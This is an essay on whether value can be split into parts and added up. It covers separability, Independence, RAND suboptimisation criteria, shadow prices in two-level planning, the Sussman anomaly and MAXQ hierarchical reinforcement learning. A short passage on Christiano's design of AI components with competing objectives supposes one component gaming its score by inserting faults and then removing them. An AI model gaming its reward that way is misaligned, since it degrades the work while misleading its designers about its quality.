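Many accounts of human value split something up and add the value of the pieces. The pieces may be people, the moments of a life, possible futures weighted by their probability, or the different things one person cares about. Critics suspect that many paradoxes about value come from splitting and adding in this way.

Theorems support two of these four sums, Harsanyi's for people and von Neumann and Morgenstern's for possible futures. The sums over moments and goods depend on whether those moments or goods are separable. Preferences can be coherent without being additive, though defenders of adding sometimes deny this. The diner in the first section ranks all four dinners consistently but has no additive U over dishes and wines.

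The critics' main examples are good experiences that lose nearly all their value if one thing is wrong: a nice outfit with clashing shoes, a fun party where one guest won't stop hitting on someone, or a job that goes well for years and ends in a bitter falling-out. Other experiences seem to multiply each other's value, as when someone sees something extraordinary with a partner instead of alone.

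Suppose a party has four elements, each with a quality between 0 and 1, and its value is the product of the four. A host with limited time can raise three of them to 1 and leave the fourth at 0.1, or bring all four to 0.7. The qualities add up to 3.1 in the first case and 2.8 in the second, so a host who maximises the sum chooses the first. But the products are 0.1 and 0.24, so the second party is more than twice as good.

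This is still compatible with additive utility. As long as no quality is exactly 0, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so a host who adds the logarithms instead of the original scores will rank the parties correctly.

The clashing shoes are a harder case. A guest who pesters people makes any party worse, so a planner can leave him off the list without knowing about the food. But shoes that clash with one outfit may be the best choice with another, so, like the gloves, they can't be scored reliably on their own. The critics' examples therefore involve two different problems, since scoring the parts better may be enough for a fragile experience, while a clash requires somebody to look at the parts together.

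### Why should preference divide into beliefs and values?

Expected utility theory also splits preference into beliefs about how likely each possible world is and values about how good it would be. Wei Dai asked in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009) why preference should divide this way.

The split depends on an axiom called Independence, a form of von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition on mixing gambles. Independence makes each possible world separable from the others.

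Wei Dai thinks that human preferences satisfy Independence at least approximately, and he wants to know why. One common answer is that anyone who violated it would be a money pump, accepting a series of trades that left them worse off. He replies that this seems to require circular preferences, and that people can violate Independence without having them.

He also points out that the same preferences can have more than one representation. For example, someone may be indifferent between an apple and some chance of a banana. We can't tell from this choice alone whether they think the chance is 50 per cent and like bananas twice as much as apples, or think it is 20 per cent and like bananas five times as much.

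One commenter proposed a counterexample to Independence in which a buyer prefers a Nintendo to a PlayStation if the game that comes with it is for the Nintendo, and the reverse if the game is for the PlayStation. Someone replied that Independence doesn't apply here because the console and the game are in the same world. Like the dinner example, this one shows only that we can't always score the events within one world separately and add them up.

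Another commenter suggested that independence often reflects our limited ability to work out consequences. If people can't tell how two events interact, they care about each one separately. Someone in the thread objected that having little information doesn't guarantee independence, because a short computer program, which takes little information to describe, could generate an arbitrary set of preferences with many interactions. So something else must explain why human preferences are as orderly as they seem.

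In some cases, a person's preferences may look separable only because they haven't learned how the parts interact. Someone who knows nothing about wine may score bottles by price and dishes by taste, and only later discover that some combinations are unpleasant. If this is common, people should report more interactions in areas they know well, which a researcher could check by comparing novices with experts.

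### Two lotteries with identical parts

Interactions matter even more under risk. Suppose a traveller needs both a ticket and a visa, and either one is useless alone. A coin toss decides what the traveller gets:

| | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Ticket and visa | Ticket only |
| Tails | Neither | Visa only |

Both lotteries give a 50 per cent chance of a ticket and a 50 per cent chance of a visa, so they have the same expected additive score, as with the coin tosses over dinner. But the traveller has a 50 per cent chance of making the trip with the first lottery and no chance with the second. More accurate scores for the ticket and visa separately wouldn't help, because the lotteries differ only in which results occur together.

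Someone who needs only one of two goods has the reverse preference. If the prizes are two keys to the same door, the second lottery always gives them a key, while the first does so half the time.

Separate planners can cause a loss in this way even if none of them makes a bad choice. Suppose one assistant arranges a traveller's ticket and another arranges the visa. Each can use either of two agencies, both of which supply tickets and visas. Each agency has a 50 per cent chance of being open that day, independently of the other. The traveller has a ½ chance of getting both documents if the assistants choose the same agency, but only ¼ if they choose different ones. Each assistant has a 50 per cent chance of getting its own document from either agency, so it has no reason to prefer one. If the assistants were instead sending two keys to the same door, either of which would open it, choosing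 different agencies would raise the chance of opening it from ½ to ¾.

### Which dimension to add up first

Li, Rohde and Wakker (2026), in *The Deceptive Beauty of Monotonicity, and the Million-Dollar Question*, put choices like these in a grid. Each row is a possible outcome of chance, and each column can be a good, a date or a person. We can evaluate each complete row and then combine the rows, or evaluate the gamble in each column and then combine the columns. If U is a sum over the cells, weighted by probability, both orders give the same answer. The traveller has to start with the rows, because the value of a ticket depends on whether there is a visa in the same row.

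Li and colleagues show that, under a few common assumptions, if every row and every column of a grid is separable, there can be no interactions anywhere in the grid. The chooser must be able to rank all grids consistently and continuously, and an increase in any cell must make the grid better. The ranking then has an additive form, with one score for each cell.

The result dates to André Nataf's work in 1948, and it now follows from Gorman's 1968 theorem. The theorem shows that if two separable groups overlap and neither contains the other, their union, their overlap and the leftover parts are separable too. Every row overlaps every column in one cell, so applying the theorem repeatedly shows that every group of cells is separable. Debreu's theorem then implies that the ranking can be written as a sum over the cells.

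An interaction can therefore appear in a dimension where nobody intended it. Li and colleagues imagine a manager who adds up money received at two dates, but is more pessimistic than expected utility allows and gives extra weight to the worse result. Suppose she gives a weight of 0.7 to the worse total and 0.3 to the better one. At the first date, she can receive 1 euro on heads or 1 euro on tails. Her choice depends on what she will receive at the second date:

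| Second date | First date: 1 on heads | First date: 1 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 on tails | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 2 on heads | 0.9 | 1.3 |

In the top left cell, for example, her totals are 1 on heads and 2 on tails, so the value is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3. She always prefers to spread the money between heads and tails. She only meant to be cautious about risk, but as a result nobody can choose for the first date without knowing about the second.

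Someone whose preferences involve any interactions must give up separability for either the rows or the columns. Li and colleagues argue that, other things being equal, people should keep it for the rows, because only one row will happen. The economist Paul Samuelson was sceptical of this reasoning in 1950 but accepted it by 1952. Li and colleagues consider separability less plausible between people than between rows, and less plausible still between dates in one person's life, though they describe this ranking as informal.

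Fairness gives one reason to think that value depends on the whole. Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that when there is one prize for two people, tossing a coin for it can be better than simply giving it to one of them. Each result of the toss is just as unequal as the direct gift, so anyone who judges the results separately will see no improvement. John Broome (1991) compared two lotteries. In the first, a coin toss decides whether both people get a prize or neither does. In the second, exactly one of them always gets a prize. Each person has an even chance of a prize in both lotteries, but someone who dislikes unequal results will prefer the first. Li and colleagues find Broome's case more convincing because it lets us judge each complete result before considering its probability.

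The theorem assumes that every possible grid is available. With a narrower range of choices, both orders may work. In many models, for instance, the order makes no difference if people receive money at only one date. An organisation with a small, fixed set of options may therefore avoid the conflict, but adding options could break one or both kinds of separability.

### How large are the interactions?

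A defender of adding can accept these examples and reply that interactions are small among ordinary options. This is often true for small changes to a smooth U, but the reply is weaker for large changes and for choices such as fish or steak, which have no small steps between them. Suppose U = xy and both goods are at 10. Increasing either one by 1 adds 10, so adding these gains gives 20 for increasing both. The actual gain is 21, so the error is about 5 per cent of it. If both goods increase by 10 instead, adding the separate gains gives 200, but the actual gain is 300, so the error is a third of it.

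Experimenters often ask people several questions and pay out on one of them at random, hoping that each answer will reveal a separate preference. Suppose an urn contains black and white balls in unknown proportions, and one question offers a bet on black while another offers a bet on white. Exactly one of these bets will win, so if a person takes both and a coin toss decides which one counts, their overall chance of winning is ½. Someone who dislikes unknown odds may therefore accept both bets because the combination has known odds.

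Li and colleagues report that a 2022 experiment by Baillon, Halevy and Li was the first to find this kind of hedging, with a presentation that made hedging especially likely. Two other experiments, published in 2023 and 2024, found none. Li and colleagues conclude that hedging will usually not be a serious problem in practice. This gives the defender's reply some support, but participants may have answered each question separately because they didn't notice the connection, and they could still care about the combined result when they get it.

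To measure an interaction directly, a researcher can compare the two lotteries. For options a and a′ in one part and b and b′ in the other, let

I = U(a, b) + U(a′, b′) − U(a, b′) − U(a′, b).

If U is additive, I is 0. In the dinner example, it is 9 + 10 − 2 − 3 = 14. Half of this, 7, is the difference in expected value between a coin toss over the two matching dinners and one over the two mismatched dinners. Asking how much someone would give up to swap the second toss for the first therefore gives an estimate of I.

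Whether an interaction of that size causes a loss depends on how much better the better option is. Steak is 6 better than fish with red wine, so an interaction of 14 makes it 8 worse with white. If steak were 20 better with red, the same interaction would still leave it 6 better with white, and the person choosing the dish could ignore the wine. The defender's reply would fail for a given kind of choice if researchers often found interactions larger than these advantages among the options people normally have. Under risk, even a smaller interaction can matter, because it can make one lottery better than another when all their part scores are equal.

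## The case for dividing the work and coordinating the parts

Organisations have to divide their work, whether or not their values can be divided in the same way. In a government or a large company, people below the top choose among fewer options and use narrower criteria. In the 1950s, economists at RAND, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force, called this *suboptimisation*. They accepted that it was unavoidable and asked how to do it without damaging the larger goal.

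### Does the lower-level test agree with the higher one?

Charles Hitch, who ran RAND's economics division, complained in *Sub-Optimization in Operations Problems* (1953) that analysts usually adopted the first plausible criterion that came to mind for ranking the options. He wrote that calculating with the wrong criterion amounts to answering the wrong question.

His colleague Roland McKean expanded the argument in a lecture, *Sub-Optimization Criteria and Operations Research* (1953). A company's bookkeepers, overhead cranes, pianos and gumdrops all draw on the same money, so a full optimisation would have to consider them all at once. No one can do that, so the main concern is whether the lower-level criterion agrees with the higher-level one. A sales department that maximises sales per dollar of selling expense, or a foreman who minimises the number of rejected parts, may reduce the firm's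 profit.

*Analytic Criteria for Judgments, Decisions, and Assessments* (Watts, 2017) reproduces a numerical example that McKean gave in 1964. One bombing system destroys 10 targets and costs $1 billion, while another destroys 200 targets and costs $50 billion. An analyst who maximises targets destroyed per dollar picks the first, because it destroys 10 targets per billion dollars and the second destroys only 4. But a country that buys the first system might spend less and lose a war.

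Suppose an analyst judges a screen of escort ships by the probability that it keeps enemy submarines away from a convoy. Hitch (1956), in *Professor Koopman on Fallacies*, pointed out that a navy could probably do best on this test by keeping all its ships in harbour. If the ships have to sail, very dense screens score best. But the navy can form only a few such screens, so it may be unable to get enough shipping across the Atlantic, which was its reason for having escorts.

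Some invented numbers show how large the error could be. A navy has 60 escorts, and each convoy contains 40 merchant ships:

| Escorts per convoy | Convoys | Ships sailing | Ships lost | Ships arriving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 120 | 3 | 117 |
| 10 | 6 | 240 | 24 | 216 |

The dense screen loses one ship in 40 and the thin screen one in 10. An analyst who looks only at the safety of a convoy picks the dense screen, and 99 fewer ships arrive. Counting only arrivals also leaves something out, since a lost ship can't sail again and its crew may die. With these numbers, the thin screen is better if losing a ship is less bad than having about 4.7 fewer arrivals (99 divided by the 21 extra losses).

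Hitch concluded from the example that a low-level criterion has to be consistent with the high-level one, here the flow of shipping. He also concluded that an analyst who keeps adding constraints to prevent absurd answers, such as a rule that ships may not stay in harbour, should suspect the criterion itself. He rejected the idea of finding the best formation for attack, then the best one for defence, and somehow combining the two. He compared this to averaging each variable and then applying a function to the averages, which fails for the same reason that the traveller's separate chances of a ticket and a visa don't determine the chance of having both.

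Analysts can avoid these mistakes without solving the whole problem. Hitch thought they could recognise the general features of the higher-level goal without working out its details, and choose a low-level criterion that fits those features.

McKean was more specific about what to check. He imagined a machinery firm deciding how to deliver parts to its customers. If the firm already owns some trucks, using them costs whatever another department could have gained from them, or their resale value if no other department wants them. What the firm originally paid is irrelevant. Using the trucks may also raise other departments' transport costs, because the goods still sent by rail no longer fill a wagon. But the trucks can carry advertisements, which helps the sales department. The delivery department's own score includes none of these effects. McKean therefore advised lower-level analysts to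 use the criterion that top executives would use if they examined the problem themselves.

Hitch later became more doubtful that an analyst could take the higher-level objective as given. In *On the Choice of Objectives in Systems Studies* (1960), he argued that there is no essential difference between means and ends, and that an analyst may often be unable to contribute at a low level without also contributing at a high one. In the convoy example, the choice of screen depends on how bad it is to lose a ship, which an expert on screens can't settle alone.

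Watts describes a RAND study of air bases that went through the same change. The Air Force had asked for the best locations for overseas bomber bases. Albert Wohlstetter, who led the study, realised that such bases would become more vulnerable as Soviet forces grew. A base near the target shortens the flight but is easier for the enemy to reach, so his team couldn't rank locations without considering how the bombers would refuel and how many would survive an attack. An Air Force general had suggested choosing bases on purely military grounds and considering costs later. That would have hidden the expense of keeping the bombers in the United States and refuelling them in the air, which roughly tripled the B-47 bomber's operating radius but multiplied the cost of the base system by ten, leaving far less money for bombers. In 1954 the team recommended basing the bombers in the United States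 and using overseas bases only to refuel them on the ground. The Air Force accepted this and saved a billion dollars in planned construction.

### Charging for what the parts share

*Combat Problems, Weapon Systems, and the Theory of Allocation* reprints a 1953 passage in which Hitch wrote that economic theory was the only discipline he knew of that had tried to explore how lower-level and higher-level suboptimisation are related. Economists usually connect the levels with a price.

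Suppose two projects share 100 hours of work. The first yields 6√h from h hours, the second yields 8√k from k hours, and U is the sum of the yields. Each project yields the most when it gets all 100 hours, which makes U 60 if they go to the first project and 80 if they go to the second. The best division is 36 hours for the first and 64 for the second, which makes U 6 × 6 + 8 × 8 = 100.

We can find this division by comparing what one more hour is worth to each project, which is about 3/√h for the first and 4/√k for the second. If one value is higher, moving an hour to that project raises the total, so the two must be equal at the best division. With 36 hours on the first project and 64 on the second, both are 0.5.

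Now someone charges each project 0.5 for every hour it uses. The first project maximises 6√h − 0.5h and chooses 36 hours. The second maximises 8√k − 0.5k and chooses 64. Neither needs to know the other's formula, or even that the other exists. The person setting the charge doesn't need the formulas either, because the number of hours requested shows whether the charge is too low or too high:

| Charge per hour | First project asks for | Second project asks for | Total |
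|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 144 | 256 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| 1 | 9 | 16 | 25 |

No other division does better. At a charge of 0.5 per hour, the most the first project can have left after charges is 36 − 18 = 18, and the most the second can have left is 64 − 32 = 32. The total yield minus the total charges is therefore at most 50 for any division of the hours. The charges for 100 hours are 50, so the total yield is at most 100. This argument does not depend on the square roots. Whenever U is the sum of the yields and the amounts the projects choose for themselves at some charge per unit exactly use up the resource, those choices maximise U.

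A price can also help when spending can only change in steps. The couple with 1,000 euros for their holiday can each subtract 0.015 units of value for every euro an option costs. The direct flight is then worth 8 − 9 = −1 and the flight with a stop 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, so the person booking the flight chooses the one with a stop. The sea view is worth 9 − 9 = 0 and the back street 3 − 4.5 = −1.5, so the other person books the sea view. Together these cost 900 euros and are worth 14, which is the best the couple can do. But the proof above doesn't apply because 100 euros are left over, so they would have to compare the affordable combinations to be sure that no other is better.

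Charging for a resource makes users take account of its cost, but not of the other effects of their choices. McKean discussed the US armed forces' practice of selling clothing, printing and sea transport to military units. He thought soldiers who buy their clothes from an allowance will look after them much as the Defense Department wants. But if they also had to buy their rifles and hand grenades from it, their choices might serve the department badly. A soldier who saves money on grenades has more to spend on other things, while the whole army bears the consequences.

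### Two-level planning

In *Two-Level Planning*, János Kornai and Tamás Lipták (1963) worked out a way to coordinate an entire planned economy. They write that Hungarian planners at the time could use mathematical programmes to find the best plan for a single industry. Planners could also check whether the plans were consistent by using national input-output tables, which record how much each industry uses of the others' products, but they couldn't use the tables to find the best plan for the whole economy.

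Kornai and Lipták (1965), in *Two-Level Planning*, the version that appeared in *Econometrica*, start from one large linear programme. This is a problem in which the total to be maximised and all the limits are sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. They divide it between a central planner and several sectors, and the planning then goes in rounds:

1. The centre provisionally divides the shared resources among the sectors.
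2. Each sector reports a *shadow price* for each resource, which is the amount by which its best yield would rise if it had one more unit.
3. The centre finds the division that would be best at the average of the prices reported so far, and averages this division with its earlier ones.
4. The sectors report new prices for the averaged division, and the process repeats.

Kornai and Lipták treat this as a game in which the centre chooses a division to make the payoff large and the team of sectors chooses prices to make it small. They prove that, under certain regularity conditions, the value of the game equals the highest total yield of the original problem. The rounds follow a method called fictitious play, in which each side responds to the average of the other's past moves.

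The same steps work for the 100 hours, although the yields there are curved. In this table, the first number in each pair belongs to the first project:

| Round | Centre's new division | Average so far | Value of one more hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 0.42, 0.57 |
| 2 | 0, 100 | 25, 75 | 0.60, 0.46 |
| 3 | 0, 100 | 16.7, 83.3 | 0.73, 0.44 |
| 4 | 100, 0 | 37.5, 62.5 | 0.49, 0.51 |

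After the first round, another hour is worth more to the second project, so the centre's new division gives it all the hours. After the second round, another hour is still worth slightly more to the second project on average, 0.514 against 0.512, so it gets all the hours again. After the third, another hour is worth more to the first project. The average division after four rounds yields 99.99, but the centre cannot know to stop there. By the sixth round the average has swung to 58 hours and 42, which yields only 97.5. Later swings are smaller, so the method converges, but slowly.

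Lacaze (1978), in *Two Linear Decentralized Procedures*, proposes a remedy for what he considers the main difficulty with this method, which is that a shadow price in a linear problem is valid only over a certain range. Suppose a sector gains 5 from each of its first 30 hours and 1 from each hour after that. With 20 hours, it correctly reports a price of 5. If the centre then gives it 80 more, only 10 bring 5 each. Lacaze's procedures use each price only within the range where it holds.

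In an earlier method by George Dantzig and Philip Wolfe, the messages go the other way. Albert and Hahnel explain in *A Quiet Revolution in Welfare Economics* that the centre first proposes trial prices, much like the person who varied the charge for an hour. The sectors then answer with plans.

Kornai (1967), in *Mathematical Planning of Structural Decisions*, reports that his group had finished programmes for three Hungarian industries (cotton fabrics, man-made fibres, and bauxite and aluminium) and that similar work was under way in forty sectors. The first calculations for the whole economy were still experimental. According to *Janos Kornai*, an article in *Public Choice*, Kornai leaned towards Friedrich Hayek's view that a socialist economy is impracticable without real market prices to convey information.

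One reason for doubt is that the centre depends on what the sectors report. Suppose the second project claims to yield 12√k instead of 8√k. The charge that balances the requests rises to 0.67, the project gets 80 hours instead of 64, and the true total falls from 100 to 98.4. If charges are actually deducted from the project's yield, it also loses by exaggerating, because its yield after charges falls from 32 to 18. But it could gain by understating. If it claimed 7√k, the charge would fall to 0.46 and it would have 34 left. Projects would have little to gain from lying if there were many small ones, since none could move the charge much, but a few large ones would be tempted.

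### Where prices fail

The guarantee that a suitable price exists depends on the set of options being *convex*, meaning that any mixture of two possible plans is also possible. Projects that have to run at full size or not at all break this condition, as do fixed costs. If a factory needs 10 units of capital to open and one more for each unit it makes, one factory making 20 units needs 30 units of capital, but two factories that each make 10 units need 40 in total. Vietorisz warns in *Decentralization and Project Evaluation Under Economies of Scale and Indivisibilities* that prices can lead to gross misallocation in such cases, though they may still give acceptable results.

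Suppose one project needs all 100 available hours and yields 100, while another needs 60 hours and yields 72. Neither can run at a smaller size. The best choice is the first project alone, but no hourly charge leads to it, because the first project yields 1 per hour and the second yields 1.2. At any charge below 1, both projects are worth running, but together they need 160 hours. Between 1 and 1.2, only the second is worth running, and choosing it loses 28 units of value. Above 1.2, neither is worth running.

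The centre can solve this problem by asking each project for its best yield from every possible allotment, instead of naming a price, and then comparing the totals. Danskin (1966), in *On Suboptimization*, calls it a trivial fact that this works when U is a sum of part scores under a shared budget. In the best overall plan, each part must make the best use of its allotment, since otherwise improving that part would improve the whole plan. The method doesn't need convexity, but each additional shared resource multiplies the number of allotments that every part has to report on.

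Danskin's main point is that even this method can fail if an opponent sees the plan and responds to it. In his example, the first player divides one unit of resources among three systems, and then an opponent divides one unit among them. In the best overall plan, the first player puts 0.465 into the first system, nothing into the second and 0.535 into the third. If an analyst considers only the first two systems, with the budgets that both players have for them in the overall plan, the answer changes to 0.434 and 0.031. The answer changes because the separate analysis fixes the opponent's budget for these two systems, while in the full problem the opponent can respond by moving resources between them and the third.

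The problem is different when preferences interact. Nothing is scarce at the dinner in the first section, so there is nothing for a price to ration. A host could penalise steak and red wine separately to get fish with white wine, but would first have to work out which dinner was best.

Prices can fail to coordinate the parts even when they share a limited resource. Suppose a lyricist and a composer share 100 hours, and their song is worth 2√(hk) if they spend h and k hours on it. The best division is 50 hours each, which makes a song worth 100. One more hour from either of them would then add 1 to the song's value, so a charge of 1 per hour looks right. At that charge, the lyricist will choose 50 hours if she expects the composer to spend 50. But if each expects the other to spend 10, both will choose 10. Their expectations will be correct, but the song will be worth only 20 and 80 hours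 will go unused. Changing the charge doesn't help. Below 1, each wants to spend more hours than the other, so their requests keep growing, and above 1 each wants to spend fewer, so the requests shrink towards zero. They can only solve this by telling each other how many hours they plan to spend.

Interactions and indivisible projects often occur together. Vietorisz cites a numerical example by Hollis Chenery (1959) in which a developing country could build a steel industry and an iron-ore mine, both with strong economies of scale. Each is profitable only if the other exists. If one official evaluates the steel industry alone and another evaluates the mine alone, each rejects the project, and the country builds neither, even though the two together would have been profitable.

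Vietorisz concludes that when such effects are important, the only reliable method is to analyse all the alternatives together in one model. But he doesn't think a central model could replace local planning. The people who know the technical details work in the firms, and a planner who can't grasp the structure of a huge model shouldn't follow it blindly. Plans also have to change while people carry them out, and the people on site are often the first to notice the need.

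### Components with different objectives

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defends a similar division of labour inside AI systems. He argues that designers can build a system from components with different objectives. The components don't each need to pursue the whole preference, as long as together they do something the designers want.

Suppose one component suggests changes to a computer program and gets a point for every fault it removes, while another gets a point for every new fault it finds in those changes. Neither score measures how useful the program is, and the two components work against each other, but their conflict can still help someone who wants a reliable program. The two projects that shared 100 hours were also in conflict, since each could have used all of them, and the charge turned that conflict into a good division of the hours.

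The rules connecting the components therefore matter as much as their scores. If the first component could earn points by inserting a fault and then removing it, or by writing changes that the second couldn't understand, the program might get worse while both scores rose. Designers of rewards for teams of learning agents face the same difficulty. Christiano's argument supports giving the components different objectives only where the designers have reason to trust the rules connecting them.

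It also assumes that they have divided the system into sensible components. This assumption was disputed in the discussion of *Refactoring Alignment*, a 2021 post in which Abram Demski breaks the problem of aligning AI with human intentions into subgoals. The objection was that a list of subgoals can be complete and still divide the problem in the wrong places.

A list is complete if achieving everything on it achieves the goal. That is a weak requirement. For example, one can prove a statement P by proving another statement Q and then proving that Q implies P. These two tasks form a complete list whatever Q is. But if Q is false, nobody can finish the first task, even if P is true and easy to prove another way.

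The same thing can happen with deadlines. Suppose a firm promises delivery within ten days and allows five for the workshop and five for the courier. If both meet their deadlines, the firm keeps its promise, so the list of subgoals is complete. But if the workshop needs seven days and the courier only two, the workshop will miss its deadline even though the firm could still deliver in nine days.

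Here the parts are reasonable and only the allotment of days is wrong. If the workshop could buy days from the courier, the two would correct it themselves. Chenery's example is harder to fix, because prices can't move the boundary between the officials responsible for steel and for mines. Someone has to notice that the two projects belong together and give both to one person. The defenders of coordination need a way to find such cases before the work begins, and prices don't provide one. Hitch's advice about criteria also offers a partial warning sign. If the people in charge keep adding special rules about how two parts must fit, they have probably separated things that belong together.

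### What the position concedes

Defenders of coordination agree with much of the case for adding values. The proof for the 100 hours works only because U is the sum of the two yields and both are in the same units. Hitch thought analysts often went wrong by avoiding money as a measure of cost when it was the best common unit available, although he didn't want them to use it everywhere. Once the price is right, each part has a score that its solver can maximise alone. But defenders of coordination deny that people usually start with this score. The first project's natural score is 6√h, but the one that is safe to maximise alone is 6√h − 0.5h, and the 0.5 depends on the other project.

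They also concede to Moore and the other critics of adding that somebody has to judge the whole. A record of submarines kept away from a convoy doesn't show how much a lost ship matters. Watts concludes from RAND's experience that there is no formula for choosing a criterion, so a subjective element always remains. Some parts, like the mill and the mine, have to stay together because their value comes from the combination.

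But this doesn't require one person to plan everything. The planner responsible for the mill and the mine can leave soldiers' clothing to the soldiers, but has to understand both steel and mining, and perhaps the railway between them. If most parts of an economy were as closely connected as these, the groups would keep growing until one planner was again responsible for the whole.

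## Do separately planned goals fit together?

An automated planner is a program that works out a sequence of actions from a starting situation, a set of possible actions and a list of goals. People who build planners have to write down every goal and how much each action counts against a plan, so when separate planning goes wrong they can usually find the action that caused it. In some of their examples, the plans clash even though the goals don't compete and the value of achieving them all is the sum of their separate values.

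### Three blocks on a table

The best known of these examples is the *Sussman anomaly*. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands next to them on the table. A robot arm can lift one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The aim is to build a tower with A on B and B on C. The planner treats this as two goals, "A on B" and "B on C". According to Futility Closet's *The Sussman Anomaly* (2024), Gerald Sussman discussed the problem in his 1973 doctoral dissertation, *A Computational Model of Skill Acquisition*, in which he presented a problem-solving program called HACKER.

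| Move | Both goals together | "A on B" first | "B on C" first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C to the table | C to the table | B onto C |
| 2 | B onto C | A onto B | B to the table |
| 3 | A onto B | A to the table | C to the table |
| 4 | | B onto C | A onto B |
| 5 | | A onto B | A to the table |
| 6 | | | B onto C |
| 7 | | | A onto B |

If the planner works on "A on B" alone, it clears A and puts it on B, which is the shortest way to reach that goal. But the arm can't move B with A on top, so it has to take A off, put B on C, and then put A back.

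Starting with "B on C" is worse. One move reaches that goal but leaves A at the bottom of a pile of three. If the planner then works only on "A on B", it takes the whole pile apart and undoes the goal it had reached. Even if it considered both goals again after the first move, it would need five moves in total, because B has to come off C before C can come off A.

All three plans end with the same tower, but the other two take more moves than the one that plans the goals together. Checking only whether both goals hold at the end would miss this loss. If each goal adds 10 to U and each move subtracts 1, planning the goals together gives a U of 17, and the other two plans give 15 and 13.

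The two goals interact through the actions, not through the preference. Having A on B adds 10 whether or not B is on C, and the goals' values simply add up. But reaching one goal changes the position from which the arm has to reach the other, and no part score includes that change, so the loss comes from an uncounted effect. The same preference would cause no loss if C had started on the table, because a planner could have put B on C and then A on B, in two moves.

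The wasted moves can sometimes be deleted after the plan is made. *Blocks World*, a set of course notes from Cardiff University, counts picking up a block and putting it down as separate steps, so the five-move plan has ten steps. In four of them, the arm picks up A, stacks it on B, takes it off and puts it down again. Deleting these four leaves the best plan. The same method works on the seven-move plan, where B's first move onto C and A's first move onto B are both reversed. But somebody has to delete the wasted steps before the arm moves, and the method works only if those steps cancel exactly. It wouldn't help, for example, if a builder had already plastered a wall when the electrician arrived.

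### When can goals be taken one at a time?

In 1987, the computer scientist Richard Korf classified subgoals by how much they interfere with each other. Subgoals are *independent* if each action affects progress towards only one of them. The shortest plans for each subgoal, carried out in any order, then form a shortest plan for the whole. Building two towers on separate tables, each with its own blocks, is an example.

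Subgoals are *serialisable* if they have an order in which a solver can always reach the next one without undoing those already reached. Socks and shoes are serialisable, because socks can go on first. The two block goals are also serialisable when C starts on the table.

Subgoals are *non-serialisable* if a solver has to undo one of them whatever order it tackles them in. Someone who solves a Rubik's Cube piece by piece will eventually have to move pieces that were already in place. From Sussman's starting position, a solver that achieves either goal by its shortest plan has to undo that goal to achieve the other.

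A planner can solve Sussman's problem only if it looks ahead. It could move C to the table, put B on C, and then put A on B. Reaching "B on C" this way takes two moves instead of one, so a planner that minimises the moves for "B on C" alone will reject the only plan that also fits the goal "A on B".

Whether separate plans fit together therefore depends largely on how firmly each commits to its details. *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection*, a set of tutorial slides, defines two goals as trivially serialisable, for a given class of partial plans, if every plan in that class for either goal can be extended into a plan for both. If the plan for "B on C" is "the first move is B onto C", a planner can't extend it to achieve both goals without undoing that move. If the plan is only "at some point, B goes onto C", another planner can insert "C to the table" before it, and the two plans fit.

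A looser plan is harder to work with because it stands for many sequences, and someone has to check that at least one of them is possible. The advice in the slides is to consider only planners for which most problems are trivially serialisable, and to choose the one whose plans are most committed. Loose plans are also useful when several objectives compete. In *Prioritized Goal Decomposition of Markov Decision Processes*, Boutilier, Brafman and Geib (1997) solve a simplified problem for each objective and then merge the results. One of their methods keeps the separate plans as loose as possible until the merge.

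Solving serialisable goals one at a time can still lose value. Korf's condition ensures that later goals can be reached without undoing earlier ones, but it doesn't guarantee that the earlier goals were reached in a way that suits the later ones.

### Two doors

Suppose a robot has to leave one room and reach a goal in the next. The near door is 3 steps away, and the goal is another 12 steps from there. The far door is 5 steps away, and the goal is another 4 from there. A planner that minimises the steps needed to leave the room sends the robot through the near door, for a total of 15 steps. The far door would have taken 9, so the robot takes 6 extra steps even though it never undoes anything.

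*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000) uses a maze of this kind to distinguish two ways a solution to a divided task can be optimal. MAXQ is a method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A programmer first divides the task into a hierarchy of subtasks, and the program then learns a policy (a rule that gives an action for every situation) for each. A set of policies is *recursively optimal* if each one is best for its own subtask, given the policies of the subtasks below it. It is *hierarchically optimal* if no other set that respects the hierarchy brings more total reward. Going through the near door is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

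Even a hierarchically optimal policy may be worse than the best possible one, because the hierarchy rules out some behaviour. In another of Dietterich's examples, a program drives a taxi, and the subtask of driving to a place doesn't allow it to pick up or put down a passenger on the way. The programmer accepts such limits to make the search smaller.

The taxi example also bears on the claim that values can be divided and added. Each action costs 1 and delivering the passenger earns 20. From one starting point, the taxi needs one move to reach the passenger, one action to pick them up, seven moves to reach the destination and one action to put them down, so the value is 20 − 10 = 10. MAXQ represents this as a sum:

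−1 (the first move) + 0 (the rest of the drive to the passenger) − 1 (the pick-up) + 12 (everything afterwards) = 10.

Dietterich proves that a sum of this form exists for every policy that respects the hierarchy, so the value of a divided task is always additive in MAXQ. But solving the subtasks separately can still lose value, because the last term depends on where the earlier subtasks leave the taxi, just as the 12 or the 4 depends on the robot's choice of door. Being able to write the total value as a sum therefore doesn't always mean that people can plan the parts separately.

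A programmer can fix the two-door problem by subtracting the penalty for the remaining journey from each exit's score. The near door then scores −3 − 12 = −15 and the far door −5 − 4 = −9, so the exit subtask selects the far door without using the second room's layout. In Dietterich's maze, the right exit values are −2 for the upper door and −6 for the lower one. He shows that with these values the recursively optimal policy is also the best overall, provided that every basic action is available within the subtask.

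The values needn't always be exact, because an inexact guess does harm only when the two routes are close in total length. Only the difference between the values matters here, and it should be 8. If the programmer guesses 5, the robot in the example still chooses correctly, because the far door is only 2 steps further. But a robot that starts 1 step from the near door and 7 from the far one would take the near door, for a total of 13 steps instead of 11.

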